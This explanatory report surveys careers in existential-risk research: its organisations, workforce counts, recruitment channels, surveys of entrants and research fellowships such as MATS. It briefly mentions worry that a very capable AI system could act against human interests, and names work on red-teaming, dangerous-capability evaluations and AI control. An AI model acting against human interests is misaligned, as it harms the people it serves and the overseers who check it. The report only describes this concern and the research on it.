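# Careers in existential-risk research: how people enter from law, policy and other fields

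## What existential-risk research is and who employs people to do it

Existential-risk research is the study of events that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future, and of ways to prevent them. It became a distinct field only in the last two decades or so. Universities offer few degrees in it, so most researchers trained in something else, such as philosophy, physics, computer science, law or epidemiology. They work in university centres, independent institutes, government bodies, AI companies and charitable foundations.

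### Definitions and hazards

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of severe harm worldwide, whether or not humanity could recover. For example, if a pandemic killed one person in ten and wrecked trade and government for a generation, but the survivors rebuilt over the following century, it would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. A pandemic that killed everybody, or left survivors who could never rebuild, would be both.

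Usage is looser than these definitions. In 2022 the US Congress defined existential risk narrowly, in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". That excludes a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow, which the wider definition includes. Extinction is also an awkward test because, as the philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so the catastrophe must lie in dying out early. Some researchers also use "global catastrophic risk", the broader term, to mean something close to existential risk. Seth Baum (2015), who runs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, told an online audience that his institute uses it for catastrophes that cause major permanent harm. Newcomers probably shouldn't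 read much into which term a job advertisement uses.

The hazards that researchers study most are artificial intelligence, engineered pandemics, nuclear war, extreme climate change and very large volcanic eruptions. The *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* from RAND, an American research organisation, adds asteroid and comet impacts. Researchers worry both that people will use AI to do great harm and that a very capable system will act against human interests. In *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats* (Physics Today, 2026), the astrophysicist Martin Rees says that outsiders can detect someone building a nuclear weapon, whereas one person in a laboratory can engineer a pathogen, and that he does not know how to remove that risk without intrusive surveillance.

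Researchers disagree about whether to study these hazards separately. *How to use your career to help reduce existential risk*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, ranks emerging technologies first. It treats nuclear war and runaway climate change mainly as "risk factors", which make other catastrophes more likely but are unlikely to end humanity themselves. 80,000 Hours guesses that work on risk factors generally does less to reduce existential risk. S. M. Amadae, who directs the Cambridge centre described below, favours studying the hazards together. She told Physics Today that an eruption, climate change and a nuclear winter can all lead to food shortages, so one measure may help against several of them. Stephen Luby, a public-health physician at Stanford, is working on one such measure, a bioreactor that turns waste methane into protein to support fish farming. Someone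 who accepts the 80,000 Hours ranking will look for a job in AI or biosecurity, while Amadae's argument gives people reason to consider food, infrastructure or disaster planning as well.

### The main organisations

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, initially for three years. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, an insider's history, calls it surprising that the institute ever started. Academic funders like a topic with prestige, a track record, a clear target and a home discipline, and the institute began with none of these. James Martin funded its start with a donation that also supported a wider school of such institutes at Oxford. For the first few years Bostrom had only three salaried researchers. The institute's first major project was a European Union study of the ethics of human enhancement, which the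 staff used partly to protect their work on questions they cared about more. In 2008 they held a conference on global catastrophic risks that helped create an academic community around the subject, and from 2011 they hired technical AI safety researchers. The institute closed in 2024, but newcomers to the field still come across its books and former staff.

Baum and Tony Barrett founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in 2011 after meeting at a conference of the Society for Risk Analysis, the main professional body for people who study risk of any kind. The institute is a think tank with no host university and operates as a project of a larger charity.

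In 2012 Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, started the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. According to the centre's *About us* page, its first postdoctoral researchers did not arrive until September 2015, and it then grew to a full-time team of fourteen.

The Future of Life Institute followed in May 2014, with a launch event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The institute's *Our history* describes a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, where AI developers met economists, lawyers and ethicists, and a later grant programme for AI safety research. Volunteers ran the institute at first, but it now has more than twenty full-time staff.

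The youngest of the five is the Existential Risk Laboratory, or XLab, at the University of Chicago. Its founder, Daniel Holz, is a physicist who studies black holes and gravitational waves. The lab grew out of a summer research fellowship that began in 2022, and for a time it was called the Chicago School of Existential Risk.

Much of the money behind these organisations, and many of the people in them, come from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find the ways of doing the most good and act on them. Many members believe that the future could contain a vast number of people, so even slightly reducing the chance of losing it would be very valuable. Philosophers call the underlying view longtermism. The movement has its own online forum, conferences and career advisers, and 80,000 Hours directs readers to all of them. It also lists "earning to give", taking a well-paid job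 and donating part of the salary. The records of a $285,000 grant to the Chicago lab show how closely the movement and the field overlap. Good Ventures' *University of Chicago* (2023), a foundation's grant record, files it under growing the effective altruism community, while Open Philanthropy, which recommended the grant, files it under growing the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk. The overlap is not complete. *Existential Risk Studies*, a summary of the field's history, distinguishes an early wave with roots in transhumanism (the hope of transforming human life through technology), a second tied to longtermism and effective altruism, and a third that came from contact with disaster studies, environmental science and public policy. People from the third wave may have little to do with effective altruism.

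### Who employs researchers, and what they do all day

Researchers at university centres do much the same work as other academics. They read, attend seminars, argue over colleagues' drafts, and write papers and grant applications. The Oxford institute produced 40 journal papers, 43 articles and book chapters and 5 books between November 2005 and July 2007. Sandberg admits that some of this work was on less relevant topics, done to pay the bills and to fit in with the rest of the university. Staff at the Cambridge centre spend part of their time working outside it. One built a bond-index project to help large investors see where their money goes, so that they could avoid fossil fuels or AI if they wished. Others have worked inside government agencies, passing on research about arms control and online regulation. The centre has also taken part in role-playing exercises with military leaders,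 where Amadae said it was "eye-opening" how easily the players could persuade them to buy more weapons. The Chicago lab has studied subjects ranging from deterring a nuclear-capable Iran to tracking pandemics through wastewater.

Independent institutes don't teach undergraduates, and they write more for officials and companies. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute describes its job as connecting scholarship with professional practice in government and industry. Most of the staff at the Future of Life Institute work on policy, outreach and grantmaking, so it may not suit someone who wants to do research full time. Other institutes are more like software labs. Researchers at METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits founded in 2023, write code and run tests, called evaluations, to find out whether AI models have dangerous abilities or tendencies.

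Several governments now employ people for similar work. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models, and the European Union's AI Office oversees the companies that make them. Policy staff in such bodies write memos, explain technical findings to non-specialists, and negotiate with other departments. For hazards other than AI, much of the government work is part of ordinary emergency planning. A 2022 US law required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk with officials from across the government, including the Pentagon and the Geological Survey, and to report to Congress every ten years. Many of the civil servants doing this work would probably not call themselves existential-risk researchers.

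AI companies employ safety researchers to experiment on the companies' own models. Some try to work out what happens inside a model when it produces an answer, which is called interpretability. Others train models to behave better, or attack them to find weaknesses before the public does. Governance staff draft internal safety policies and deal with regulators.

Grantmakers read proposals, question applicants, consult specialists and decide who gets money. They need broad knowledge of one field and the ability to spot a bad plan quickly. By one estimate from inside the profession, only 30 to 60 people in the world do this for AI safety, and together they give out hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Their largest employer is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

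People can also enter the field through non-research jobs. Most of these organisations need staff to run finances, hiring, events and communications, and a growing institute may find it harder to recruit a good head of operations than another researcher.

### How many people do this work

Nobody seems to have counted the whole field. The existing figures cover AI safety, the technical research and governance work aimed at keeping advanced AI from causing serious harm. The fullest come from Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, which estimated that AI safety had about 400 full-time equivalents (each equal to one person working full time) in 2022, 300 of them technical. By September 2025 the estimate was about 1,100, with 600 technical and 500 non-technical. *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working*, a post from January 2023, estimated that about 400 people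 had jobs directly on the problem (90% confidence interval 200 to 1,000), in line with his 2022 figure, plus perhaps 800 in complementary roles.

McAleese began with a list of 70 technical and 49 non-technical organisations. For each one, he checked its staff page, LinkedIn and publications, then made what he called an "intuitive guess" at how many people there worked on AI safety. Where only some of the staff did, he guessed the fraction.

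Readers thought the result was too low. The list mostly leaves out people who work on AI safety in ordinary university departments or at organisations that don't describe themselves as AI safety organisations, and it was missing several Chinese groups. McAleese listed 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but a reader from the center counted 18. Another reader noticed that McAleese's figures for past years had risen since his earlier estimate, which suggested that he had missed people the first time. The reader inferred that the true number of technical staff might be 50% to 100% higher than the current count, or roughly 900 to 1,200. McAleese replied that part of the rise came from a change of method, since he now assumed that each organisation had had its present headcount from the day it opened. This weakens the inference, but the complaint about missing people stands. Of 954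 AI safety papers that two leading machine-learning conferences accepted in 2026, only about 150 had an identifiable tie to a known safety organisation or funder.

Other errors make the count too high. A researcher at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, listed at 25 posts, thought that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the risks of very advanced AI. A good part of the apparent fivefold growth in non-technical posts since 2022 also probably reflects a longer list of organisations. In the table McAleese published, 294 of the 489 non-technical posts are at organisations that already existed by 2022, the year for which he had estimated 100 such posts in total, though those organisations have no doubt grown since.

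There appears to be no full count for 2026, only a partial one for the companies. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg column, Parmy Olson (2026) wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a digest of the column, gives her figure as about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. McAleese's tables put about 105 people at the same four companies. Hiring in the six months between the two counts can hardly explain the difference. Olson's figures include about 200 people at OpenAI and McAleese's include 25, which suggests that the two were counting different kinds of job.

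There is no comparable figure for biosecurity, nuclear risk and the other hazards, and McAleese did not try to supply one. He lists three people at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, while the centre gives fourteen for its whole team. It would also be harder to decide whom to include in a wider count. Epidemiologists, arms-control officials and climate scientists are numerous, and most of them work on dangers well short of the existential, so the total would depend almost entirely on which of them were included.

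## How people first meet the field and decide to move into it

Most people first learn about existential risk by accident, through a book, a friend or a talk, often years before they work on it. The move into the field usually has four stages. A person starts to worry about a danger, meets someone who already works on it, tries a small piece of work (a talk, an internship, helping with another researcher's project), and finally commits with a doctorate or a job. People skip stages or take them in another order, and many stop partway.

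### Two routes to the same centre, and one unfinished one

Matthijs Maas went through all four, as he described in a staff profile for Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), where he worked on AI governance. Around 2013, as a master's student in international relations at Edinburgh, he read *The Limits of Safety*, Scott Sagan's book on near-miss accidents in Cold War nuclear forces. In several cases, only luck had prevented accidental escalation. The book persuaded Maas that even highly skilled operators might not be able to make accidents rare enough, given the damage a single one could do.

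In 2014 he was working at a Dutch think tank when he went to an Amsterdam workshop by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of CSER. Their conversations convinced him that nuclear weapons were only one of many extreme risks. Over the next few years he worked in diplomacy and consulting, and kept up the interest on the side by talking to people in effective altruism and helping members of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute with research. He also joined an early network on the politics of AI at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The network later became the Centre for the Governance of AI.

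In 2016, CSER selected him to give a student talk at its first conference on catastrophic risk. He used what he already knew to try out a new subject, speaking about what people who wanted arms control for AI could learn from nuclear nonproliferation. At the conference he met Hin-Yan Liu of the University of Copenhagen, and their conversations led to a doctorate in international law under Liu's supervision. After that he joined CSER. Getting from Sagan's book to the Cambridge job took him at least six years.

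Maas warns readers not to take the story too seriously. He says he had no overall plan and was often just reading the next interesting thing, so any account he pieces together afterwards will miss much of the luck. The 2016 talk, for example, looks like the decisive step because a future supervisor happened to be at the conference. Another student may have given an equally good talk, met nobody useful and gone into consulting for good, but a research centre wouldn't publish a profile of that student.

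Tom Hobson reached the same centre with hardly any of these steps. According to his CSER profile, he studied the history and politics of Central and Eastern Europe at Glasgow, worked briefly and unhappily in corporate sales, taught English abroad, and then did communications and fundraising for charities. He returned to Glasgow for a part-time master's in global security, where he became interested in how technologies carry the politics of the people who make them. His doctorate at Bath was about the US military's plans for emerging technology. He had also worked as a consultant on biosecurity projects. He doesn't mention a moment of alarm about human extinction or a mentor in the field. He already had expertise and research questions, and found CSER a fairly natural place to combine them.

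He also disagrees with much of what the field takes for granted, and part of his research is on the politics of existential-risk studies. He thinks the biggest dangers come from exploitative resource extraction and damage to the planet. He is wary of the idea that new technologies will transform society, and worries more that they will reproduce existing inequality. He tells newcomers that they will probably find parts of the main texts either very agreeable or "very, very disagreeable", and should read them anyway.

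Unlike both men, who wrote after they had entered the field, Marais (2026) wrote *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* while she was still trying to get in. She is a freelance web designer who was already uneasy about what AI was doing to her trade when, in late 2025, a website recommended a video about AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress. She took an introductory course in effective altruism, booked calls with two career-advice services and volunteered for two AI safety organisations, redesigning an events page for one and a whole website for the other. For six months she treated her paid work as a side project. By June 2026 she had some promising leads but no contract, so it was too early to tell whether volunteering would get her into the field.

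### What people say drew them in

Surveys can show whether such stories are typical, although the best ones come from organisations that pay for recruitment and want to know whether it works. Open Philanthropy ran one between September and November 2020, described in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021). The foundation sent it to 242 people whom it or its advisers considered especially promising, and 217 replied. Most worked on, or were interested in, what the foundation called longtermist priority work, which meant mainly AI, biosecurity and building the effective altruism community. The survey took perhaps three hours, and each respondent received $200 to keep or give to charity.

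The median respondent first heard of effective altruism or related ideas at age 20. A friend, partner or other personal contact played some part in 79 of the 217 cases (36%), but no single person had introduced more than two respondents. Rose also asked what had most helped people reach their present work. On one measure, drawn from each respondent's few largest influences, about 40% of the credit went to organisations, 30% to specific people, 15% to books, blogs and other writing, and 10% to local groups and discussion forums, though these shares depend on how one sorts the answers. When respondents listed their main influences without prompting, they named effective altruism groups more often than any of the other 33 items Rose was looking for.

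Open Philanthropy had tried to find people who had come to its advisers' notice since mid-2017, yet their median year of first contact with the field was 2015. Rose infers that people typically took two to four years to get from first contact to serious involvement, which fits Maas's story quite well.

The high response rate doesn't account for people who were never invited. Rose says the data mostly cover success stories and capture very little about people who started towards this work and then turned away. The data also omit anybody the advisers didn't know and most people who joined very early or very late. Some channels seem to have put off even people who succeeded. Respondents reported bad feelings about, or harm from, organisations and writings linked to the rationalist community (an online movement devoted to clearer reasoning) more often than for the others.

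The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, repeated the exercise in 2023. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a post by one of its grantmakers, reports the results for 329 people, including staff of AI companies and policy organisations. Each named, unprompted, the four most important influences on their career. A university group was named by 82 people (25%), 80,000 Hours by 66 (20%), an effective altruism conference by 38 (12%), and the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI safety, by 37 (11%). Sixty per cent named at least one programme or organisation that the foundation was funding.

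That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the foundation found some respondents through the organisations whose influence it was measuring, and people who know that a funder is asking may well think first of things it funds. The foundation acknowledges both problems in its post. 80,000 Hours nevertheless relies on the figure in *AI safety fieldbuilding*, where it argues that the field would not have grown nearly as much without active recruitment. But an influence can matter to someone without changing where they end up, so a survey of people who entered the field cannot show how many would have entered anyway. Catherine Brewer, who now makes AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving, guesses in the same foundation post that her friends at Oxford led her to take AI safety seriously about six months earlier than she otherwise would have. She adds that this led her to a summer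 fellowship, so a small head start may have had larger effects later.

The surveys of the effective altruism community are much larger and open to more people. The invitation to the latest, *Please Take the EA Survey 2024*, welcomed anyone engaged with the movement, "however loosely", and 2,078 people took part. Many community members care more about global poverty or animal welfare than about extinction, so the results describe a population that the field recruits from rather than the field itself. The table compares the 2024 results with those of *EA Survey 2022* and Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*.

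| Share of respondents who | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| first heard of effective altruism from a personal contact | 16.3% | 22.6% | 17.9% |
| first heard of it from 80,000 Hours | 12.8% | 13.5% | 15.8% |
| called 80,000 Hours important to their getting involved | 50.7% | 58.0% | 59.2% |

Books, articles and blog posts came third in 2024, at 12.7%. The online forum LessWrong, the rationalists' main meeting place, introduced 39% of respondents in the 2014 survey but less than 10% in 2024. The figures for 80,000 Hours are high partly because its own links brought in 18.5% of the 2024 respondents. Without those respondents, its share of first contacts falls from 15.8% to 11.5%, and the share who call it important falls from 59.2% to 53.2%, though it is still the factor people cite most.

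Personal contact seems to matter more for getting involved than for first hearing about the ideas. In 2024, 61% of highly engaged respondents called personal contacts important to their involvement, compared with 27% of less engaged respondents. Contacts may lead people to become more engaged, but engaged people may also make more contacts because they go to more events. Rethink Priorities sorted about 1,200 written answers by whether the movement's outreach had produced the first contact. In 31% of cases, people were reached through active outreach, such as an advertisement or a student group. In another 24%, they found something like a book or a website for themselves. The remaining 45% involved no outreach, though some of these people may have encountered it later.

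These surveys would probably miss people like Hobson, whose account doesn't mention effective altruism or any of its organisations. A biosecurity specialist or an arms-control official might well ignore a questionnaire about a movement they don't belong to. The evidence on how people first meet the field is therefore mostly about those who came through effective altruism, though that is probably the most common route for AI.

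### What student groups, courses and advisers do

The stories that accompany the 2023 results show more clearly than the survey answers how a reading group changes someone's career, although the grantmaker who collected them says she chose them partly to make her case. Gabriel Wu arrived at Harvard, received a copy of *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk, and joined seven to ten people who met weekly in a dining hall to discuss the subject. Older students kept reminding him to apply for things. He attended a technical bootcamp, became director of the university's AI safety group and eventually took a job at OpenAI. He remembers it being important that the others believed in him and made sure he didn't get lost along the way.

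Adam Kaufman, also at Harvard, had assumed that nobody would build a dangerously intelligent machine in his lifetime. He joined a reading group there for AI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course, and made most of his close friends in it. At a retreat he met Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, and he now works at Redwood. In both stories, the group made an abstract worry more concrete because people of the same age were already acting on it. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* suggests that events and programmes generally work this way, by bringing people who have read about a danger online with some detachment together with others at the same career stage, so that they start to see changing careers as a real possibility.

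A few universities account for about half of the influence of such groups, at least in the older data. Respondents to the 2020 survey mentioned 66 groups, and those at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received 44% of the credit that went to groups, according to Rose. Open Philanthropy had privately scored the expected value of each respondent's career, and when Rose weighted the answers by these scores, the four universities' share rose to 53%. Their groups were older than most of the others and had had more time to influence people. A fair number of respondents had also founded or organised the group they credited, so part of the benefit came from running it, which most members never do.

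People usually take introductory courses after they have begun to worry about existential risk. Ryan Kidd was a physics doctoral student in Queensland whose interest had moved from climate activism to modelling nuclear winter and then, after reading *The Precipice*, to AI. He took the first AI Safety Fundamentals course, applied unsuccessfully to two research institutes, and then joined the pilot of MATS, a research fellowship that he now directs. A course gives newcomers a shared vocabulary and something to put on an application, but few people seem to regard it as a turning point. In the 2023 survey, only 5 of the 329 respondents named the online version of AI Safety Fundamentals among their top four influences. Most were describing events from 2020 to 2022, however, so such courses may matter more now.

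Career advisers help people move from being interested in the field to applying. Neel Nanda, now a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, was a second-year student at Cambridge who expected to go into finance when he had a call with 80,000 Hours. He came away thinking that he had been too perfectionist, and that he only needed to find out more about AI safety, not to be sure it was right for the rest of his life. The adviser also put him in touch with people doing the work, some of whom he already knew but hadn't had the nerve to approach. After graduating he nearly accepted a full-time job at a trading firm, but spent a year on three AI safety internships instead. He says that the first had no useful impact and the last didn't suit him, but the three together convinced him that he had realistic job options.

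Much of the advice is more general. Sudhanshu Kasewa, who has spoken to about 1,400 people as an adviser at 80,000 Hours, says he often makes surprising progress by having them describe their present job, their motives and what they need from a career. For people who are not ready to apply, 80,000 Hours recommends small tests, such as writing up the facts on a narrow question to see whether research suits them. It also suggests contacting organisations that have no vacancies, since it knows many people who found unadvertised posts. This advice is useful to newcomers who have contacts but rather discouraging for others.

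### Whether the channels select for a shared outlook

The same few books, groups, forums and advisers recur in these accounts. Ahmed and colleagues (2024) treat this as a problem in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, published in the journal First Monday. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They studied four of its activities: online community-building (including forums and career advice), forecasting AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. In their view, recruitment and research reinforce each other.

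They illustrate the argument with an imaginary computer science student interested in AI ethics. She joins a student society and reads *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of very capable machines. Online discussions about doing the most good persuade her to work on risks from AI. She takes a job building language models and spends her evenings reading safety papers on the same community's forums. So the people who taught her about the problem also advised her on her career and now supply the research she uses to judge it. If they are wrong about something basic, she would have trouble noticing. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) treats the study as a warning about intellectual monoculture in a group that relies heavily on trust and reputation.

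This describes well a path that many people have followed, and Wu and Kaufman come quite close to it. It is harder to tell how much the channels filter out people who think differently, rather than attract people who already agree. Finding out would require tracking everyone who came to a first meeting, including those who never came back, but the surveys cover only successful entrants.

There is some evidence that hiring filters who enters the field. Advisers told Marais to make herself more visible and to signal her "alignment", meaning her commitment to the cause, and several people suggested that she write in public. She doubted that this was a good use of time for an operations specialist, for example. One reader replied that almost every job in the effective altruism world seems to require some degree of alignment. Another reader, Ben West, who hires for such jobs, shared her doubts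 about public writing and said applicants should show success at the job itself. But his list of ways to find highly skilled generalists included asking people he knows well for referrals, and he acknowledged that this keeps him from hiring outside his circle.

The usual reply is that any new field recruits through networks, because at first there is nobody else to recruit. Transformer's mostly critical article *The perils of AI safety's insularity* accepts much of this. AI safety had a small pool of talent and worked almost alone for close to a decade, so its tight social network is no surprise, and academics in other subjects also marry and hire one another. Networks also save time. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently chosen people for a new team, told Transformer that he has to vet a stranger from the internet, whereas with somebody he knows it is "just so much easier".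 Ahmed herself argued at a Stanford workshop that the community's ideological overlaps had made its field-building enviably effective, according to the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society.

The reply explains how the networks arose, but it is a weaker defence of still relying on them when students in ordinary computer science departments want to work on AI safety. It also misses part of the complaint. A young chemist may get a job through a supervisor's friends too, but they are unlikely to care what she believes about the long-term future of humanity. Ahmed and colleagues object to channels that pass on moral convictions and factual claims together, which makes it hard for a newcomer to accept one and question the other. Hobson's career suggests this is not true everywhere, since CSER hired a critic and lets him study the field's politics.

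The routes into the field may also be widening. The grantmaker at Coefficient Giving thinks that before 2023 many more people came to AI safety through effective altruism, and that it is now more common to find AI safety directly, though she gives no figures. Marais started with a video about AI, which fits the newer pattern, but further reading soon led her into what she calls "the EA funnel", and her first course was an introduction to effective altruism.

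## Research fellowships: selection, training and what becomes of the fellows

A research fellowship is a paid, fixed-term programme, usually of two to four months, in which a newcomer does research under a mentor. It suits people who have read about a danger and perhaps met someone who works on it, but have no work of their own to show an employer. Ryan Kidd was roughly in that position when he joined the pilot of MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security). Most of the data on who gets into fellowships and what they do afterwards come from MATS.

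### From application to job

*UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*, a notice from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes three selection rounds: a written application with a 20-minute reasoning test, a paid remote work test, and an interview with reference checks. Applicants to MATS write two long answers, take a reasoning test and name two referees. Those who want to run experiments on AI models then take one or two more tests, covering coding and "research taste" (roughly, the ability to tell a promising research question from a dull one). The coding test takes three to five hours.

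The next step is to find a mentor. MATS divides its work into streams, each with a research agenda and one or more mentors. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* compares applying to streams with applying to PhD supervisors. Mentors rank the applicants they want, applicants rank the streams, and a matching process uses both sets of rankings to give each successful applicant a single offer. GovAI pairs each fellow with a supervisor and gives fellows two weeks to explore before they choose a project. PIBBSS, a fellowship for researchers from other disciplines, does its matching during interviews and tells applicants that they don't need a project in mind. Expectations can differ even within one programme. Some of the policy mentors in MATS's *Policy and Governance* give fellows a list of topics, while others want people who arrive already convinced of a starting point.

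Fellows then spend most of their time on one project. At MATS they can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, and most also meet weekly with a research manager, a staff member who helps when a project stalls. They usually submit a research plan midway and present their results at a symposium. Policy fellows write memos, papers or comments on regulations, and one pair of mentors wants to see something new every week.

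By the end of a fellowship, a fellow has finished a piece of work under a senior researcher. For someone from outside the field, that mentor may matter more than the work, because an employer who knows the mentor can ask about the fellow. Mentors' opinions are hard to compare, though. After 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, MATS recommended that mentors evaluate fellows in a standard format, since very selective hiring was keeping promising candidates out. In the winter 2023–24 round, mentors told MATS that 41% of the fellows they evaluated could get an offer from an AI safety team within a year.

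Most fellows don't go straight to an employer. MATS offers a funded extension of six to twelve months, subject to the mentor's endorsement and an anonymous review of the fellow's work. About 75% of fellows continue into the extension, which accounts for around 60% of the total time fellows spend in the programme. Pivotal, a London fellowship, funds up to six more months for strong projects and accepted about 90% of applications in its last round of extensions, according to Häberli, Tilman and colleagues (2026) in *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)*. ERA, in Cambridge, offers funded positions of six months or more only to its "top fellows", according to Reuben (2026) in *Apply to the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship 2027*. A place at MATS may therefore lead to a year or more of work, with a decision about the extension after three months.

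### How the main programmes differ

The table gives the terms of recent rounds. They change quickly, so anyone applying should check the current notice.

| Programme | Length | Pay | Subject | Whom it is for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, winter 2027 | 12 weeks | $19,200, plus housing | AI safety, from experiments to policy; biosecurity | Adults of any background |
| GovAI research track, winter 2027 | 12 weeks | £12,000 | AI governance | Early-career to senior; usually people with graduate study, or research or policy experience |
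| ERA, winter 2027 | 10 weeks | £10,000, plus lodging | AI governance and technical AI safety | Any career stage |
| Pivotal, summer 2026 | 9 weeks | £6,000, or £8,000 for senior fellows, plus £2,000 towards housing for people from outside London | AI safety research and policy | First-year undergraduates to experienced professionals |
| PIBBSS, winter 2026–27 | About 3 months | $3,000 a month, plus housing | AI safety, drawing on other disciplines | Doctoral and postdoctoral researchers |

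GovAI and ERA both pay £1,000 a week, but ERA also covers lodging, while GovAI's notice mentions only travel, lunches and a desk. Location also affects pay. The organisation behind PIBBSS, now called PrincInt, holds its winter programme in Cape Town and offered $4,000 a month with housing support for its summer programme in London. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026* paid $21,000 for three months in Washington, but only to people who already had the right to work in the United States. MATS has raised its stipend from the $15,000 it advertised for the twelve weeks of summer 2026. Pivotal is lengthening its programme to about 15 weeks from January 2027, according to a post by its co-director Tobias H.

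A senior academic in another subject is probably closest to the kind of fellow PIBBSS wants. It lists ecology, linguistics and political theory among the relevant fields, and expects fellows to use their own discipline rather than retrain as programmers. For people who don't want to do research, GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* offers the same £12,000 for projects in areas such as communications, events and policy engagement. Past fellows have organised an event series and designed a training programme for policymakers. GovAI lists operations and communications staff among the people the field most needs, so this track may suit a generalist like Marais, the web designer who spent six months volunteering.

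All five programmes are mainly about AI. Pivotal Research was originally the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative, and its fellowship used to cover global catastrophic risks more broadly, including biosecurity. Pivotal ran its first separate biodefence fellowship from August to October 2026, and MATS added a biosecurity track that autumn. Someone who wants to study nuclear war or volcanic eruptions will find little in these programmes and may do better at a university centre, such as the Chicago lab with its own summer programme.

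### How MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows

The most detailed evidence on selection comes from MATS (2026), a set of 31 unsigned analyses dated May 2026 and hosted on a website separate from MATS's own. The writer had access to application scores and mentors' evaluations and makes recommendations for the next round, so the analyses look like an internal review, but it isn't clear that MATS issued them as an official report. MATS's own posts confirm the broad outline of the selection process but give none of the numbers. The written summaries in the analyses contradict the tables in several places, and the tables are safer to rely on.

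According to the tables in MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied. A language model screened out those who clearly fell short, leaving 1,991. It then graded these applicants against a set of criteria, and 804 advanced to the last stage, a review by mentors. Mentors invited 519 to a work test or interview and put 189 on their ranked lists. MATS made offers to 126 people, or 5.7% of applicants, and placed the other 63 on a waiting list. The number of offers is more reliable than the number who reached the mentors. The accompanying description of the process gives rounded figures of 2,200 applicants and 120 offers (5.5%), but it gives only about 600 for the last stage, and another of the analyses gives 1,064.

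Most applicants, 1,683 of them, chose the empirical track, which is for experimental work on AI models. The language model rated them on research skills (R), technical execution (T) and soft skills (S). It also judged how close their experience was to the streams they wanted, and this set a multiplier, m, on research skills:

total = 0.50 × m × R + 0.35 × T + 0.15 × S

The multiplier was 1.0 for direct experience, 0.85 for adjacent and 0.60 for distant. Technical execution was itself a weighted average of machine-learning engineering (50%), software engineering (30%) and mathematics (20%).

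Suppose an applicant scores 80 for research, 67 for technical execution and 90 for soft skills. (These scores out of 100 are invented; the real scale was much smaller.) With direct experience, the total is 40 + 23.45 + 13.5 = 76.95. With adjacent experience, the research part drops to 34 and the total to 70.95; with distant experience, they drop to 24 and 60.95. To make up those 16 points through technical execution alone, the distant applicant would need a score of about 113, which is impossible. A good researcher from a remote subject therefore started well behind an equally good one from machine learning. However, the penalty depended on the stream, so the same person could presumably count as distant for one and adjacent for another. Outsiders therefore have reason to look for mentors whose work is near their own.

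Someone at MATS chose these weights by judgement. MATS's *A3 — Are the composite weights right?* tests them by calculating which weights would best have predicted whom the mentors ranked. In that calculation, the weight on research skills rose from 50% to 57%, the weight on mathematics also rose, and the weight on machine-learning engineering fell to zero. The improvement in prediction was small and could be due to chance. Changing the multipliers also made almost no difference, but this doesn't show that the penalty for distant experience is fair. If mentors undervalue outsiders, a formula that predicts mentors' choices well will also score outsiders too low.

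According to MATS's *B5 — Does the policy/governance rubric work?*, the policy tracks assessed analytical communication instead of technical execution, and research skills had two multipliers, one for policy relevance and one for technical relevance. A former official with little technical knowledge could therefore do well on the first multiplier and badly on the second. Few applicants did badly on both. The research rating best predicted whether mentors would rank an applicant. In random pairs of one ranked and one unranked policy applicant, the ranked applicant had the higher research rating about 79% of the time, compared with 66% for communication. Mentors ranked none of the 91 applicants with low research ratings.

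Among the 82 policy applicants who took a writing test, those whom mentors ranked had the same average score (3.2) as those whom they didn't. This conflicts with the written summary of MATS's *D4 — Work test score distributions &amp; sub-score relationships*, in which the ranked group scored visibly higher. Only 16 applicants were ranked, so the test may still have some value that doesn't show in such a small group. Of the 445 people who chose the Policy and Strategy track, 17 (3.8%) received an offer from MATS, compared with 6.4% of those who chose the empirical track. Many people chose several tracks, so some of the 17 may have received offers for other work.

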